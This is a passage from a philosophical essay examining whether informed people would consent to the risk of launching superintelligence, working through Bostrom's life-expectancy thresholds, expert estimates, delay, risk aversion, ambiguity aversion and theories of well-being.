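Even how to combine experts' estimates is open to dispute. Lohn imagines two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, a figure in between makes sense. If they have independent evidence and each has good grounds for thinking catastrophe unlikely, their combined evidence makes it less likely still, and a standard rule gives about 4%. If instead they have some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, the combined evidence in favour comes to 32%.

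Surveys like the one from 2023 also measure a different probability from Bostrom's x, which is the probability that everyone dies if somebody launches superintelligence now. The researchers surveyed were estimating the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, which also depends on whether and when anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be very dangerous, but that nobody will manage to build it, could honestly answer 1%, and that answer would be no reason to accept a launch.

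A more candid proxy might keep the full spread of estimates. Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against, and treating the rest as ignorance. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence that the odds are one in four, or may have hardly any evidence and be guessing. A single number doesn't show which, and an informed person would surely want to know.

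A proxy who gives the informed person a spread of estimates also needs a rule for using it. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 99.9%, she would accept the risk at the low end and refuse it at the high end. If she cares only about life expectancy, she can weight each estimate by how much she trusts it and use the mean. But many people dislike gambling on unknown probabilities, and that dislike is part of their attitude to risk. Someone also has to decide whose estimates to include.

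The last option is to start from the risk-bearer's own views and work out how the evidence would change them. This fits the idea of consent best, because it is the only method based on what this particular person would think. But it won't produce a single informed view, because people who start with different beliefs can use the same information correctly and still disagree. Suppose one woman thinks there is a 1% chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and another thinks the chance is 50%. Both then learn of a test result that is three times as likely if superintelligence would be catastrophic as if it would not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the first moves to about 3% and the second to 75%.

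The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who begin with identical views and know one another's conclusions cannot disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical starting views problematic, and for AI it looks plainly false. At a public event at Harvard, the audience began with an average risk estimate of about 50%, roughly three times the researchers' mean, although people who attend such events are hardly typical.

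To use risk-bearers' own views, the proxy also has to find out what they believe. Many people have probably never thought about superintelligence, and some who have will hold false beliefs. The proxy has to correct those without replacing every belief he disagrees with. Even if he manages this, some people will accept the launch and others will refuse. The claim that informed people would accept the risk then becomes a claim about how many of them would, which nobody can establish by describing one imagined person.

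### How much good a launch would do

Beliefs about the benefits matter as much as beliefs about the danger. In Bostrom's simplest model, everyone who survives the launch can expect to live 1,400 years. But superintelligence might leave humanity alive without curing ageing, or the treatments might never reach most people. Suppose, then, that a launch which avoids catastrophe brings 1,400 years only with probability d, and otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they have now. Launching raises life expectancy if

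(1 − x) × (1400d + 40(1 − d)) > 40.

| Chance d of gaining 1,400 years | Life expectancy if there is no catastrophe | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41 years | 3% |

A 1% chance of living 1,400 years adds fewer than 14 years on average, so its threshold is lower than the 33% threshold for a certain gain of 20 years.

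The proxy therefore has to choose d as well as x, and the surveys described above don't help with d because they were mainly about harm. Someone can oppose a launch without thinking that d is small. Häggström fiercely attacks Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!* but agrees that the prospects for radical life extension would be excellent if someone built a superintelligence that shared human goals. Developers may expect more from AI than the public does, and a proxy who takes d from developers would then get a higher threshold.

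The two beliefs also tend to go together. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary tool may see little danger in it and little chance of a cure for ageing. If she puts x at 1% and d at 0.02%, her threshold is about 0.7%, so she refuses. Someone who expects AI to become immensely powerful may put x at 50% and d at 10%. Her threshold is 77%, so she accepts, even though she thinks a launch is fifty times as dangerous as the first person does. A proxy could easily obtain consent by combining the first person's view of the danger with the second's view of the benefits, but very few people may hold both beliefs.

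### Never, or later and safer

The 97% threshold also depends on the belief that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Many people who oppose a launch want a delay instead. Field let respondents choose among never building AGI, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon, and building it as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most, chose "eventually, but not soon". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a recent book that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

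Suppose that ten years of safety research would reduce the risk to 10%. Bostrom's models give everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch, so about 78% of people survive the wait. Counting the years that people live in the meantime, waiting is worth

0.78 × 0.9 × 1400 + 9 ≈ 990 years,

while launching now is worth (1 − x) × 1400. Launching now is better only if x is below about 29%. An informed person who believes that she can wait would therefore refuse a 50% risk, which she would have accepted if the alternative were never.

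The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a delay, because it implies that 22% would die within ten years. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, the figure is closer to 8%, and even Barnett's estimate of nearly a billion deaths would make it about 12%. Using 8% lowers the threshold for launching now to roughly one in six. Medical progress without superintelligence would further reduce deaths during a delay. Bostrom considers a world that is confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during fifty years of extra safety research than would die during ten years at present.

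The belief that AI could be launched later and more safely may be wrong. In Bostrom's models, waiting gains little if safety research is very slow. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, less careful developers might continue in secret, or computing power might accumulate and make later progress more sudden. A developer might add that if it doesn't launch, a rival will. An informed person who believed this might prefer a 50% risk from one company to a 60% risk from another, but still wish that both would stop.

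Bostrom's later models also allow for learning. In one of them, the risk from the first AGI-level system is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers then test the system as they make it safer, and dangerous systems fail more often. Although 50% is far below the 97% threshold, in most of his scenarios the best policy is to wait at least briefly, launching sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. An informed person with these beliefs would therefore want to see the test results before deciding whether to consent.

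## Which attitude to risk the informed person is given

Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that would double their remaining life on heads and kill them immediately on tails. He thinks they might still refuse if heads also added an extra year, even though flipping would then give them slightly more time on average than refusing. Someone who refuses has not misunderstood the odds, and more information about the bet would not change her mind.

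Information about superintelligence would not settle how cautious the informed person is either, so the proxy has to choose her attitude to risk. The two standard ways to describe caution are to count each extra year of life as worth less than the year before, and to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

### When extra years count for less

Bostrom's simplest model treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40 years. But many people would want ten extra years much more if they could otherwise expect 30 years than if they could otherwise expect 1,390. Economists call this diminishing returns, and they often describe it with a formula known as constant relative risk aversion:

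u(L) = L^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Here L is the number of years someone lives, u(L) is how much she values them, and γ controls how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts the same. If γ is 0.5, the value rises with the square root of the years, so living four times as long is only twice as good.

Take the choice between 40 certain years and a launch that brings either 1,400 years or immediate death. Suppose that each lifespan is a fixed amount and that death has a value of zero. Launching is then better if

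(1 − x) × 1400^(1−γ) > 40^(1−γ), that is, if x < 1 − (1/35)^(1−γ).

The threshold is about 97% when γ is 0. It falls to 93% at γ = 0.26, 83% at γ = 0.5 and 30% at γ = 0.9. These figures, like the other thresholds below, are illustrative calculations rather than estimates of what real people would accept. They would be the same if lifespans varied as Bostrom's constant death rates imply, because that variation lowers the value of both options by the same factor.

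Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 as his middle value, with 0.15 and 0.35 as alternatives, based on health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. The coin flip suggests these values may be too low. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. With a γ of 0.9 she would accept up to 7%, which is probably closer to what most people would accept. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter his results, which mostly concern when to launch, but the highest value he tries is 0.35.

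Nobody has lived for 1,400 years, so applying these estimates to superintelligence is also a large extrapolation. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, on which extra years eventually add almost nothing. If this curve makes someone with 40 years left as cautious about small changes to her lifespan as a γ of 0.26 would, her threshold for the launch is 77% instead of 93%. Two people could therefore make similar choices about ordinary medical risks and still disagree about superintelligence.

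If γ is 1 or more, the value of a life falls without limit as its length approaches zero, so no prize could justify any risk of immediate death. (At exactly 1, economists replace the formula with the logarithm of L.) But people do accept small risks of immediate death for small benefits, such as when they cross a road to buy milk. The usual fix is to set a floor, for example by treating immediate death as if it were one more year of life. At γ = 1, the threshold is 49% with a floor of one year and 27% with a floor of one day. At γ = 2 with a floor of one year, it is only about 2%. The proxy therefore has to choose the floor too, and no evidence about AI would help with that choice.

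*The AI Dilemma*, by the economist Jones (2024), asks when a society should continue with AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. His models apply the same kind of curve to consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, rather than to years of life. With a γ of 1, Jones finds that large gains in consumption can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. The same γ ruled out every risk above, but it doesn't here because he does not treat death as a consumption of zero. With a γ of 2 or more, the models justify only small risks. At γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption already provides half of the benefit that unlimited consumption would, so even a huge boom can't compensate for much danger. Jones adds that these findings extend to explosive growth.

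Much more risk is acceptable in the models once AI also lowers death rates, as Bostrom notes. An informed person who expects superintelligence mainly to make her rich may therefore refuse a risk she would accept for a cure for ageing.

### When bad outcomes count for more

A person can also value every year equally and still be cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this kind of caution, called risk-weighted expected utility. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) illustrates it with someone considering leaving a dull, stable job for a risky start-up. The job is worth 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its average is 4.01, so someone who cared only about averages would slightly prefer it.

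Buchak describes the gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. The person is sure of at least 1. She has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. A risk function, r, then turns each of these probabilities into a weight. For a cautious person it might be r(p) = p², so that an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance gets a weight of only 0.09. The start-up is then worth

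1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) ≈ 3.1,

and she keeps her job. A bolder person, with r(p) = √p, would value the start-up at about 4.9. In a gamble with only two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the formula is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

A puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais is part of the case for a separate theory. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides, so anyone who averages the values of the outcomes should choose the same way both times. Buchak's theory can explain the switch, which diminishing returns to money can't, because it gives full weight to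 the guaranteed $1 million.

For the launch, r(p) = p² gives

(1 − x)² × 1400 > 40, that is, x < 1 − √(1/35) ≈ 83%.

If a successful launch adds only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − √(40/60), or about 18%.

| Risk attitude | Threshold if success brings 1,400 years | Threshold if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| No aversion | 97% | 33% |
| γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| γ = 0.5 | 83% | 18% |
| r(p) = p² | 83% | 18% |
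| γ = 0.9 | 30% | 4% |
| γ = 1 or more, no floor for death | 0% | 0% |

The rows for γ = 0.5 and r(p) = p² match because, when a gamble brings either one prize or nothing, squaring the chance of the prize has the same effect on the threshold as taking the square root of its value. The reasons for the two attitudes differ, though. A woman with a γ of 0.5 thinks her later centuries would be worth less to her than her next few decades, whereas one with Buchak's risk function may look forward to every century equally but be unwilling to stake her life on getting them. A person can also have both attitudes, which lowers her threshold further.

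### Choosing for a stranger

Buchak thinks many different risk functions are rational, since a person can apply any of them consistently. She considers a somewhat narrower range reasonable. Someone who never leaves home because she might die in a car accident is consistent but gives the worst case too much importance. Within the reasonable range, people may choose as they like.

Buchak thinks you should sometimes avoid risks for other people that you would take for yourself. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain from either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, which are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would ease the pain of a pulled muscle a little. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. But if you don't know how he feels about risk, Buchak thinks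 you should use ice, even if you would choose heat for your own shoulder. She thinks you could use heat if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

She generalizes this into the Risk Principle. When you decide for someone, you should use his own risk attitude if you know it. Otherwise you should assume he has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

Her argument depends on what you could say to him afterwards. If you use heat and he has a pulled muscle, he may ask why you didn't use ice, and "It might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible when he is in agony. If you use ice and he has a spasm, "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a good answer. Bad results require a stronger justification than good ones, so you should be more cautious than someone who goes by the average outcome. But you also owe him some explanation if he misses out on relief, so you shouldn't consider only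 the worst case.

Buchak also denies that a majority's willingness to take a risk is enough to justify taking it for someone else. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy chocolate. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks you may not take it on the acquaintance's behalf. This is a serious problem for the argument that informed people would accept the risk from AI, because even a perfect survey showing that 70% of them would accept a launch would not be enough to justify it.

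Her example concerns one man whose attitude is unknown, whereas some of the people exposed to AI would certainly refuse. That seems to strengthen her point. But you can give each acquaintance whichever they want, heat or ice. Nobody can launch superintelligence only for the people who want it, so protecting the cautious means denying everyone else a chance they would have taken.

The principle also counts against a developer who uses his own risk attitude. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, compares this with paternalism, in which someone overrides another person's will for her own good. Mogensen thinks imposing your own risk attitude is harder to justify if you accept that both attitudes are reasonable, because you can't claim to know better, as a typical paternalist would. A developer who sincerely tries to predict what others would want may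 still project his own attitude onto them, since people often misjudge how much risk others would take.

### What counts as within reason

Buchak admits she can't draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. According to Mogensen, she has suggested elsewhere that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is not unreasonable but is close to the limit. In her formula, this means r(0.5) = 1/6. By comparison, someone with r(p) = p² cares three times as much about the worse half.

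That limit fixes the risk function at only one point. If the rest of the function follows the same kind of curve as p², the threshold is about 75% when success brings 1,400 years and 15% when it brings 60. If the limit instead allowed caring nine times as much about the worse half, the thresholds would fall to 66% and 11%.

So someone with the most cautious attitude that Buchak thinks reasonable would still accept a 70% chance of killing everyone, given Bostrom's beliefs about the benefits and a choice between now and never. Most people would probably find that astonishing. One explanation is that the calculation still counts the fourteenth century of life as much as the first. With the same risk function and a γ of 0.9, a person's threshold would be 13%. Under Buchak's principle, the proxy should be cautious when weighting bad outcomes, but the principle doesn't specify how much people should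 value extra centuries. Buchak thinks there is no default for what people value, so the proxy would have to find out or choose.

A proxy could also use the word "reasonable" to dismiss inconvenient refusals. A developer could call a person who refuses a 5% risk of death irrationally timid, like the woman who never leaves home. But that woman gives up a great deal to avoid a tiny risk, while a 5% risk of death is much larger than most risks people accept in daily life. Buchak leaves open whether a proxy must defer to someone whose known attitude is unreasonable. If the proxy doesn't have to defer, whoever decides which attitudes are reasonable also decides whose refusals count.

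### Which option is the cautious one

Ice is obviously the safer treatment, because its worst result is that the pain stays moderate. The choice would be less obvious if the shoulder injury would eventually kill the man without treatment. Bostrom makes this point when he compares superintelligence with surgery.

A rule that considers only the worst case doesn't help decide whether to launch superintelligence, because someone could die tomorrow with or without it, and the worst case is therefore much the same. Buchak's theory does better because it also considers how likely each outcome is. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) presents her approach as an alternative to the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should take precautions against serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain. Her approach often recommends similar policies but also weighs the downsides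 of the precautions. The precaution of never building superintelligence could mean losing a great many lives.

The cautious choice also depends on how long the person has left to live. With a power curve at Buchak's rough limit, someone with 60 good years ahead would accept a risk of up to about 70% for a chance at 1,400 years of life. Someone with one year left and the same risk attitude would accept up to 94%, because she has much less to lose. A proxy who wants to be cautious on behalf of everyone has to decide whether that means protecting healthy people from the risks of a launch or protecting dying people from the harm of a delay.

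The choice is easier if a later launch would be safer. In the earlier example, ten years of research reduced the risk to 10%, and someone who cared only about average lifespan would launch now if the present risk was below about 29%. The threshold is still about 29% with r(p) = p², or with a power curve at Buchak's rough limit, because both options are gambles for nearly the same prize and everyone prefers a better chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk. A high γ does lower the threshold, because it gives a lot of weight to the few years that people are sure to live while waiting. When waiting is possible, much depends on how quickly research would reduce the danger, which is a question about beliefs.

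A very cautious attitude to risk can have strange implications, depending on which outcomes it is cautious about. Mogensen discusses an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that humanity's survival is itself a gamble, since the future could be wonderful or terrible. Pettigrew shows that someone who wants to maximize total welfare and gives enough extra weight to terrible futures could end up favouring voluntary extinction. Pettigrew treats this as a reason to distrust such calculations when setting priorities.

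### From one shoulder to eight billion people

The Risk Principle is about choosing for one person, but Buchak uses it as a premise in an argument about how society should share out benefits. Like Rawls, she imagines people behind a veil of ignorance, who don't know which member of society they will be. She assumes that each has an equal chance of being anyone and gives them all the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. They would then choose policies that give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. A proxy might use this method to ask what an informed person would accept if she could turn out to be anyone alive.

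*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) shows that someone behind a veil of ignorance can share everyone's attitude to risk and still choose a policy that everyone likes less. In one example, two people, Cat and Dan, each give their own worse outcome three times as much weight as their better one when the two are equally likely. Under the first policy, a coin flip decides which of them gets 52 units of welfare and which gets 24. Each values this at 31. Under the second, Dan gets 32 for certain, while Cat has an even chance of 24 or 56. Each values this at 32, so both prefer the second policy. Someone behind the veil could be either person with either result, so she faces four equally likely outcomes under each policy. Using the same cautious risk function, she values the first policy at 31 and the second at 30, so she chooses the first.

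Nebel also finds cases in which the person behind the veil chooses a policy that leads to a worse distribution however the uncertainty turns out. He is criticizing Buchak's theory of distribution, and his examples don't undermine her advice about the shoulder. But they are a reason to be wary of inventing one informed person to represent everybody. What that person would consent to could differ from what every actual person would choose, even if they all shared exactly the same attitude to risk.

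Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes a different premise, that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. To use this assumption when choosing the basic rules of a society, they would need to know how many people would end up in each social class under each set of rules. Weithman doubts that they could have this information, and argues that people choosing fundamental principles of justice should not be allowed to use it even if they had it. He explicitly sets aside the premise about risk attitudes, so his objection doesn't affect the Risk Principle either. A proxy who used the veil to decide about superintelligence would face a similar difficulty, since nobody knows how many people would share in the gains.

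Mogensen's objection concerns the step from one person to a group. A proxy could combine everyone's risk attitudes into one and apply it to the group's total welfare, or could first work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then combine the results. The first method can permit a choice that everyone affected would reject. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes, which is the reason for having the Risk Principle, supports starting with each person. Pettigrew replies that the proxy must justify to those affected only the choice of risk function, not every choice that follows from it. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because people would still have good reason to feel disrespected if the proxy ignored their unanimous preference.

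Starting with each person works for Bostrom's question, which concerns only people already alive, but not for people who may never exist. Calculating how good a gamble is for someone requires a value for every possible outcome, and Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare at all in an outcome where she never exists. He concludes that respect for other people's risk attitudes may have little bearing on decisions about the distant future.

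### When nobody knows the odds

So far the informed person has had a definite probability of catastrophe to work with. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) considers people who have no such probability. In one example, you know that one coin is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. You might reasonably think each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but many people would pay more for a bet on the fair one. Experiments have found this preference, known as ambiguity aversion, among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

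Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. A risk-averse person dislikes a wide spread of possible prizes, and an ambiguity-averse person dislikes a wide spread of possible chances of winning one. If he is right, the Risk Principle should cover ambiguity aversion too. A proxy who doesn't know someone's attitude would have to assume that they are as wary of unknown odds as a reasonable person can be. Buchak's formula can't represent this, so Stefánsson uses a different theory, in which people can value a chance of something in its own right.

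A simple version shows how much this might matter. Suppose a person values a chance c of surviving the launch at √c. If she knows her chance is 50%, she values it at about 0.71. Now suppose two equally credible experts disagree, one putting her chance of survival at 99% and the other at 1%. The average of the two chances is still 50%, but the average of the values she gives them is about 0.55, the value she gives a known chance of 30%. For her, the experts' disagreement is as bad as raising a known risk of death from 50% to 70%.

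Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, while life tables give fairly reliable odds of dying without it. Ambiguity aversion therefore tends to favour refusing the launch. It would favour refusal less strongly if the alternative were also hard to predict, as with a long international pause that some countries might secretly break.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a proxy should make this assumption. Some think ambiguity aversion is irrational, in which case a better-informed and more rational person would get rid of it. Others think it is rational. Stefánsson also cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argues that it may be acceptable in people's choices about their own lives but not in judgments about what is best for society. On that view, a woman could refuse to bet her own life because the odds are unknown, but a proxy deciding for everyone should not refuse for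 that reason.

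## Which values the informed person is given

The proxy also has to specify what the informed person cares about, because odds and caution matter only to someone with something to gain or lose. Bostrom uses quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as one, and a year of pain or disability counts as less. QALYs cover the length and quality of a person's own life, but people also care about things that affect neither.

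### What life-years leave out

Bostrom discussed the gaps with readers when he posted the paper online. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient's own preferences, as if a planner were deciding when to operate.

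Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He wrote that he would not defend the paper's focus on existing people as correct, or as his all-things-considered view. He had isolated one element of ethics to analyse it, and it might later form part of a more complex view. In the surgery example, he presumed that the patient would make the final decision, and said that someone could still work out the trade-offs to help her choose.

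This is a reasonable defence of a paper about people's interests. But a proxy has to predict what a whole person would say, so he can't leave the other elements for later.

Bostrom addressed some of these concerns. He thinks people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out, since an old woman might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake while a young man might want to hurry it for his grandmother's. This covers only relatives who are already alive. On the wish to understand the world, he replied that AI could explain things better and that most technology is already a black box to most people. That may satisfy someone who wants explanations, but it doesn't meet the wish for the world to stay recognizable.

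Another commenter said that many people, religious or not, distrust the pursuit of immortality and think of Icarus or the Tower of Babel. The prospect of such a transformed society might repel them almost as much as the end of humanity. A third commenter believed that most people give radical life extension no priority, and asked how the results would change if it had no value.

If the death rates before and after the launch are set equal in Bostrom's general formula, only the quality of life changes, from q₀ to q₁, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − q₀/q₁. Someone who expects life to become twice as good would accept a risk of up to 50%, someone who expects it to become 10% better would accept up to 9%, and someone who expects no improvement would accept none.

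Bostrom also assigns a positive quality to life after a successful launch. One commenter feared that whoever controlled the superintelligence might keep people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If a year of servitude were as bad as an ordinary year is good, each 1% chance of 1,400 years of servitude would count as much as a 2% chance of immediate death.

### Caring whether humanity survives

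Suppose the informed person values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of her own life, and believes that humanity will survive unless a launch destroys it. Launching is then better if

(1 − x) × (1400 + V) > 40 + V, that is, if x < 1360/(1400 + V).

| Value of humanity's survival, in years of her own life | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
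| 100,000 | 1.3% |

Someone with a V of 40 would be just willing to give up the rest of her life to save humanity. She would still accept a 94% chance of destroying it, because under the formula, 1,400 years are worth 35 times what she was willing to give up. If extra years lose value quickly, with a γ of 0.9, the same willingness to die for humanity lowers her threshold from 30% to 18%.

Humanity might also die out without superintelligence. If a successful launch would remove that danger, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would accept any risk of extinction from the launch that was smaller than the risk without it. Caring about the future is therefore not always a reason to refuse, although it usually favours waiting if waiting makes the launch safer.

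A commenter tested this by changing Bostrom's timing model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, existing people do best by launching after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008. In the model, the longer wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, but roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch, including many who never agreed to the sacrifice.

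Bostrom and a critic of the paper disagree about how much people care about humanity's future. The critic argued that voters and governments clearly care, since governments plan climate policy decades ahead and any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive went on to lead happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on future generations than on comforts for current citizens, and leave their successors large debts. The critic seems right to answer that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

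Another commenter defended Bostrom's focus by citing falling birth rates and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked the simplest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people did find it uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future. Since developers say superintelligence could bring such a future, an informed person who believed them might care more about extinction than the average survey respondent.

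Häggström thinks most people would react with disbelief if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He anticipates the reply that these people are confused about their true preferences, which are closer to Bostrom's model, and calls this a kind of paternalism. His prediction is a guess, but the reply he criticizes would let a proxy replace any of people's values that the proxy found inconvenient.

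### Who gains and who bears the risk

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter used this to compare two deals. The first carries a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the second, 97% of people, chosen at random, are certain to die, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both. The commenter expected most people to find the second deal horrible, and argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

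Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He added that the second deal leads to extremely unequal outcomes, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. They might prefer the first deal, in which everyone shares the same fate. A life-year average can't represent their view or the commenter's.

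The average also doesn't show who benefits. If one person in ten gained 1,400 years and the others gained nothing, the threshold would still be 77%, just as if everyone had a one-in-ten chance of gaining them. But if people knew they would gain nothing, self-interest would give them reason to refuse any risk.

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, even if everyone would gain equally from a success. The old and the sick may die while waiting, and people with hard lives lose less if the launch goes wrong. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations, so they have less time to wait.

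The difference can be large. Suppose again that ten years of research would cut the risk to 10%. A woman who can expect five more years has about a 14% chance of surviving the wait, so she should prefer launching now unless the present risk is above about 88%. A healthy young man with a yearly death rate of 0.1% will almost certainly survive the wait, so he should prefer launching now only if the present risk is below about 10%. If the present risk is 50%, she would favor launching and he would favor waiting, even if they have the same beliefs, attitude to risk and degree of selfishness.

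A proxy therefore has to choose whose interests count and how much. Some theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. His argument seriously challenges critics who assume that caution protects the vulnerable, but it depends on the poor receiving the new medicine. It also concerns what would benefit people, and the woman with five years left might still refuse an earlier launch that would benefit her, for her grandchildren's sake.

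### What she would want if she knew everything

The proxy could try to avoid choosing any values by asking what each risk-bearer would want if she were fully informed. This is the theory of well-being that Sobel and Enoch debated. Sobel traces it to John Stuart Mill, who let people acquainted with two options judge which was better. Richard Brandt, one of the theory's main modern defenders, proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", the process of repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind.

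The information has to be vivid because a list of facts may not show someone what a life would be like. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes the informed person as someone who fully comprehends, "both intellectually and imaginatively", the ways her life might go. Rosati and Sobel doubt that anyone could do this.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his examples is an Amish person whose way of life depends partly on not knowing what very different lives are like. Someone who already knows those other lives can't experience Amish life as the Amish do. The informed person might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But it is hard to say what someone with hundreds of remembered lives would want, or whether she would stay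 sane.

A defender could reply that a theory doesn't have to rank every possible life, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to settle every borderline case. The informed person needs to compare only a few futures, such as 40 more years, an early death and a very long life. That is a smaller task, but nobody can describe a very long life from experience.

The other problem is that so much information might change her into someone else. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes Rosati's argument that a fully informed self's judgments lack authority over the actual person. One reason is that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. A timid man may want to become brave, for example, and giving his timid self more facts won't show whether he should. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals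 can count among a person's motives.

That reply helps if people keep their ideals once they are informed. If vivid knowledge of other lives replaced a woman's ideals, her informed self would judge the launch by standards she doesn't hold. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes desire-based theories as motivated by the intuition that the goals used to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her. A proxy who gives someone enough information to change those goals loses the main reason for consulting her desires.

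### The ideal advisor

Peter Railton's version of the theory is based on what a person's informed self, knowing her actual circumstances, would want her to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie wouldn't need a drink himself, but he would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear fluids. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal advisor.

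Using an advisor avoids some mistakes. For example, someone who knew everything would have no use for a library but could still advise an ignorant person to visit one. The advisor still has to understand all the relevant lives, though, so the problem of comparing them from one standpoint remains. Sobel adds that the advisor might see ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and might even think the actual person would be better off dead. In the case of AI, an advisor who remembered centuries of perfect health might think 40 ordinary years hardly worth protecting and recommend an enormous gamble, even to someone who likes her life as it is.

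Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes a stricter limit. A person's informed self can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, or one she has no rational way of acquiring. The informed self's advice can therefore rest only on changes of desire that could be publicly justified, and it depends on what information could be reliably conveyed to her. For AI, this would rule out the argument "you would agree if you could see what I see". The proxy would need a case that the risk-bearer could follow and come to accept, and a proxy who had such a case might as well present it to her.

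### A life of 1,400 years

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why this kind of advice is hard to apply to some choices. Paul imagines someone with the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already changed say they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. The change would teach the person something they can't learn any other way, and it would also alter what they care about. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar.

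Living for 1,400 years would probably be transformative in both ways. The informed person couldn't learn from any present evidence what her ninth century would feel like, or whether she would still care about the people and projects she cares about now. Nobody has lived that long, so she can't ask someone with experience, as the would-be vampire can.

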